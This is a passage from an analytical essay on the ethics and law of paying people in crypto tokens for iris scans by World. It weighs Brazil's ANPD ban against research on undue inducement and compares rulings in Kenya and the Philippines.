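Interviews can show that both kinds of participant existed, but not how common either was, because the reporters spoke to a handful of people who were willing to talk. The interviews also can't show what anyone would have done without the tokens. The reporting includes almost no one who walked away. The only refusal in the article is do Carmo's own, after an employee in Heliópolis led her towards the machine with little explanation.

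### Whether the tokens were a payment

"We don't store, sell, or purchase biometric data," Ryuji Wolf, the company's local operator in the Philippines, told the Daily Tribune (*Tech firm to appeal NPC privacy order*, 2025). The company says that the tokens give users a share in the network and that the scan only stops anyone from claiming them twice.

This argument has some merit, because a network that gives its currency to its users spreads the gains from its growth more widely than one that keeps everything for its founders and investors. Débora and her son treated the tokens as an investment. The company also told Agência Mural that it had never set a value for the tokens in reais or any other currency, and that only the market did.

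The tokens influence people's decision to be scanned equally, whether the company calls them a share or a fee. Sales data would help show whether people treated the tokens as cash, as they did if most participants in São Paulo sold their first ones within days.

### Undue inducement

An inducement is usually called undue when it is so attractive that people ignore or underrate a risk they would otherwise refuse. The best-known critic of this idea is the bioethicist Ezekiel Emanuel, who was at the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) when he wrote *Undue inducement: nonsense on stilts?* (2005). *The ethical permissibility of financial incentives* (Al, Brehaut and colleagues, 2026) sets out his argument before disputing part of it. Emanuel argues that offers of money, most of them job offers, routinely lead people to do things they would not otherwise do. He adds that in medical research,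 an ethics committee reviews each trial and should reject any with unreasonable risks. If a dangerous trial gets through, the committee has failed, and paying participants less would not have made the trial safe.

Halpern, Volpp and colleagues (2021), in *Effectiveness and ethics of incentives for research participation*, tested the worry on patients deciding whether to join one of two real trials. One trial compared ways to stop smoking, and the other tested a programme to get hospital patients walking. They randomly assigned each patient an offer of no payment, a smaller payment or a larger one, and recorded who consented.

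| Trial | No payment | Smaller payment | Larger payment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smoking (654 people) | 21.8% consented | 35.9% (US$200) | 47.1% (US$500) |
| Walking (642 people) | 45.4% consented | 48.1% (US$100) | 43.0% (US$300) |

Patients also rated the trial's risk on a ten-point scale. Halpern and colleagues found no evidence in either trial that a high risk rating put patients off less when the payment was larger, as it should have if money dulled their sensitivity to risk. Larger payments had no significant effect on how long patients spent reading about risks, how well they understood the trial or whether they felt coerced.

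In the smoking trial, which is the most relevant to the Brazilian case, the larger payment more than doubled the consent rate, yet patients seem to have weighed the risks much as they did without it. In her vote on the company's appeal, Miriam Wimmer reasoned that people who came for the money gave little thought to the risks. That may have been true in São Paulo, but people can come for the money and still consider the risks.

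Ngo, Kim and Chiong (2021), in *Evidence for the Ethics of Incentivizing Clinical Trial Enrollment?*, warned against reading too much into the result. Bioethicists have no agreed definition of undue inducement, and a study of this design can only rule out effects above a threshold that the researchers choose. Suppose consent falls from 40% to 25% among people who see a high risk when they are not paid, but stays at 40% when they are. The chosen threshold would count this as undue inducement, but would not if consent fell only to 26%. The objection has some force, but the estimates were consistent only with effects far smaller than the threshold, so a considerably stricter threshold would have led to the same conclusion.

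The results apply only partly to iris scans. The payments were at least as large in dollars as those in São Paulo, which supports the company's case, but they went to patients in the United States, where incomes are higher. The patients also had consent forms with a section on risks, in the kind of trial that ethics committees review. Commercial iris scanning has no such committee, and Emanuel's defence of payment relies heavily on that review.

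In *An experimental test of whether financial incentives constitute undue inducement in decision-making*, Ambuehl (2024) studied how payment affects the information people seek. American undergraduates were offered either US$3 or US$30 to eat whole insects. Before deciding, they chose between a video with reasons to try it and one with reasons not to. At US$3, 81.2% picked the encouraging video, and at US$30, 88.7% did. A person in São Paulo who was counting on the tokens may likewise have watched encouraging TikTok videos rather than a privacy lawyer's warnings.

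Ambuehl checked whether the higher payment led to worse decisions. After deciding, participants saw, touched and smelled the insects, and stated the lowest sum for which they would eat them. Anyone who had agreed for less had made a mistake. About a fifth of choices were mistakes at US$3 and just under a tenth at US$30. A second analysis, which allowed for the payment having changed the sums people stated, found larger losses at US$30 but also larger gains. Neither analysis supported allowing the transaction at low pay and forbidding it at high pay, and a second experiment, in which 406 people could accept €20 to €80 to risk losing €100, didn't support this either.

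This is awkward for the ANPD, whose order has the same structure, since it forbids paying someone R$280 for a scan they could legally have for free. However, Ambuehl also found that a regulator who cared much more about losses than gains should prohibit the transaction at any price. His participants could also inspect the insects soon after deciding, whereas someone who has been scanned may wait decades to learn whether it was a mistake.

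Another sense of undue inducement is closer to Wimmer's concern about economic pressure. Al and colleagues describe a person who distrusts the researchers and does not want to take part, but enrols because the money is too hard to refuse. That person may judge the risk accurately and still act against their own will. Scholars including Emily Largent and Alan Wertheimer take the opposite view. Their thesis, which appears in slides held by NIH, is that "Payment never coerces" and that it threatens consent only if it distorts how people see risks and benefits.

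Al and colleagues concede that research on this kind of pressure is lacking. They propose measuring it through regret and dropout, and suggest a provisional limit of €100 for incentives, though they add that what counts as a large payment differs between groups. The full grant in São Paulo was close to that limit, at between about US$90 and US$122. For World, it would be useful to measure whether people who were offered tokens later asked to withdraw consent more often than people who were scanned without the offer.

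### Exploitation and paternalism

Exploitation means taking unfair advantage of someone, which can happen even when that person makes no error of judgment. A woman behind on the rent can understand the scan, want the tokens and still get a bad deal because she is in no position to bargain. Herrera and Facadio (2025), in *Comercialização de dados biométricos*, call paid scanning a form of "consented exploitation" and add that the public then blames the participants for having agreed.

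Two weeks after the ANPD's order, the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), an American research and advocacy group, published a similar argument by its scholar in residence, Justin Sherman. *Paying for Iris Scans* (Sherman, 2025) praised the ANPD for recognising that payment has more influence on people in financial difficulty. Sherman argued that rich people can afford to refuse, so a market in personal data leaves the poor under more surveillance than everyone else. His objection therefore applies to companies paying people for their data in general.

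But if the deal is bad because the company pays too little, the obvious remedy is to make it pay more. Largent, Emanuel and Fernandez Lynch point out in *Filthy Lucre or Fitting Offer?* that, outside research, taking goods without paying is theft unless they are a gift. Abadie, Anderson and colleagues (2025), in *Pursuing Fair and Just Compensation for Research Participants*, criticise "payment conservatism", ethics committees' preference for minimal compensation. By this reasoning, the order looks perverse, because it lets the company scan a woman in São Paulo who is behind on the rent but forbids it to give her anything in return.

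A further objection is that the ban is paternalistic. Adults accept money for risky activities such as roofing, commercial fishing and drug trials, and the state does not normally treat their consent as invalid because they need the money. A ban on paying for scans denies about R$280 to the people it is meant to protect, who must then find the money elsewhere, perhaps on worse terms.

Al and colleagues reject the comparison with work because being a trial participant, unlike most jobs, requires no skill. This is a weak distinction, since plenty of paid work requires little skill. Their stronger argument is that consent to research must meet a higher standard than consent to a job, because people have a special interest in what happens to their bodies. The LGPD similarly sets stricter rules for consent to the use of biometrics, and the ANPD has to apply them whether or not one agrees with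 them.

Payments to research volunteers can be divided into three kinds. Reimbursement covers expenses, compensation covers time and inconvenience, and an incentive is anything extra meant to persuade people to take part. In a survey of 610 American research ethics professionals, 97% accepted reimbursing healthy volunteers, but only 58% accepted using incentives to motivate them. An hour at Brazil's 2025 minimum wage paid about R$7, so bus fares and an hour's time would explain only a small part of the R$280 paid for a scan, and the rest was an incentive. The ANPD could have let the company pay for fares and time, which would have met part of the complaint about unpaid scans, but its order banned all financial compensation.

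Evidence on what a scan was worth to the company, why it chose its sites and how acceptance varied with income would help show whether it exploited people. Research on paying people to join clinical trials gives limited guidance. Halpern and colleagues found no evidence that payment drew in poorer patients disproportionately. Benson, Patel and colleagues (2026) later analysed the same experiments in *Financial incentives to address representativeness in randomized clinical trials* and found that incentives were associated with smaller enrolment gaps between Black and White patients. They welcomed this because trials should include the people the treatments are for. Iris scans offer no comparable medical benefit. World's participants are more like healthy volunteers in drug trials, who, as Al and colleagues note, come mainly from economically disadvantaged groups.

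### Attention and information

The objection about information assumes that people offered money lose interest in what the scans are for. In São Paulo, poor explanations may have done as much as the money to leave people uninformed. An employee told do Carmo that the scans would "improve the technology in the future". The company told Agência Mural that it used them to train identity-checking systems that it meant to sell to others, and that they would also help tell humans from AI. Even a visitor who didn't want the tokens would have struggled to work out which purpose they were agreeing to.

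The natural remedy for poor information is to give a short explanation before the scan and ask a few questions to check that the visitor has understood. The company could test the objection by offering tokens to only some visitors and comparing their answers with those of the others. If paid visitors understood as much as unpaid ones, as in Halpern's trials, the objection would give no reason to ban payment. If they understood less even after a clear explanation, the ANPD's case would be much stronger.

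### An iris cannot be replaced

People cannot change their irises after a data leak the way they can change a password. Hogan Lovells' *Philippines orders halt to biometric data collection by global identity platform* reports that the Philippine privacy commission relied on this point and warned that one breach could leave someone open to identity fraud for life. Mário Gazziro, an information engineering professor at the Federal University of ABC, told Agência Mural that poorer people were handing over data they would need in the future.

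This objection concerns the scan more than the payment, since an unpaid scan is just as hard to undo. Payment matters because it exposes more people to the risk, and because someone short of cash may give too little weight to a distant harm. An independent technical audit of the stored fragments of iris code could help show how large the risk is. If the risk were high, banning payment would be too weak a response, and if it were negligible, the objection would largely disappear.

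### Kenya and the Philippines

Authorities in two other countries, one of them Kenya, have ruled that World's tokens invalidated consent. Civil society groups including the Katiba Institute challenged the scans in Kenya, saying that people received tokens worth about US$50 for them. On 5 May 2025, in *Republic v Tools for Humanity Corporation*, Justice Roselyne Aburili of the High Court of Kenya held that the consent was neither free, specific nor informed. She described the tokens as a possible "irresistible incentive", especially for vulnerable people who did not know their rights, and wrote of "luring desperate and poor Kenyans".

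On this point, she moved quickly from what participants might have felt to a finding that they did not consent freely, and she quoted none of them. But she also based the ruling on findings that agents had accepted terms on users' behalf, that the companies had not carried out a proper impact assessment, and that they had sent data abroad without showing that they met the legal conditions.

The court prohibited the companies from collecting biometric data without an adequate assessment or with consent induced by the tokens. Like the Brazilian order, the ruling does not rule out unpaid scans. Unlike the ANPD, the court also ordered the companies to erase the data already collected, within seven days and under the data protection commissioner's supervision. The Katiba Institute later welcomed the deletion.

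The Philippine National Privacy Commission went further and stopped the scanning itself. In an order dated 23 September 2025 and made public in October, the commission found that the tokens created "undue financial pressure", according to BitPinas' *Why the NPC Ordered World to Stop Iris Scans in PH*. *NPC halts TFH biometrics collection* (Ronda, 2025) reported payments of 2,000 pesos to about 5,600 pesos (US$100). The commission had sworn statements from users, one of whom said that the only reason for registering was "the promise that I would get money or an incentive". This is only one person's account, but it is better evidence than anything public in the Brazilian case because it directly concerns whether that person would have registered without the tokens.

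The commission also objected that users received a 29-page privacy notice immediately before the scan, and that the company had not proved its claim that the Orb deletes images within seconds. A consent form mentioned keeping image data for up to ten years. Wolf replied that the company had complied with the law and called the order a "surprising reversal" after a change in the commission's leadership. The company said it would ask the commission to reconsider.

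In a later statement, reported in the Daily Tribune's *NPC* (2025), the commission called paid scans "consent by necessity, disguised as choice". It added, "When consent is bought, it is not freely given". This second objection would apply to anyone who accepts any payment, however small, and not only to people in need.

### How far the ANPD's reasoning reaches

Wimmer's vote is ambiguous in the same way. Taken literally, her statement that consent obtained for money cannot be free would also invalidate the consent of pharmacy customers who let the store keep their CPF number in return for R$3 off. The rest of the ANPD's reasoning does not require that result. The inspectors objected to a payment that strongly influenced the decision to consent, and R$3 rarely does. A CPF number is also not sensitive data, and the pharmacy might have a legal basis other than consent for storing it.

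A harder, intermediate case would be a gym that offered R$20 off its monthly fee to members who enter by fingerprint. The data are sensitive, but the reward is small and members can easily refuse it. The gym would have a decent defence under the inspectors' reasoning, particularly if it deleted the fingerprints of members who left. World had no such defence, because it offered poor people a large sum relative to their income for data that the inspectors believed it could not delete. Their reasoning is weaker for wealthy people, although the order covers everyone.

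Some of those who welcomed the order would set different limits on payment. Data Privacy Brasil (2025) supported a particular measure, calling the January suspension of incentives positive, whereas Sherman distrusts payment for personal data in general. He also warns that data bought from a few people can help build recognition systems that track everyone else, a harm that the sellers' free consent does not remedy. Herrera and Facadio explain that a bill before Brazil's Congress, no. 36/2025, would amend the LGPD to ban the sale of sensitive biometric data even when the person consents. The ban would apply regardless of the size of the reward or the participant's income.

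The ANPD has not gone that far, but it has not named any reward it would accept for an iris scan. Its board rejected even gradual payments and rewards for inviting friends.
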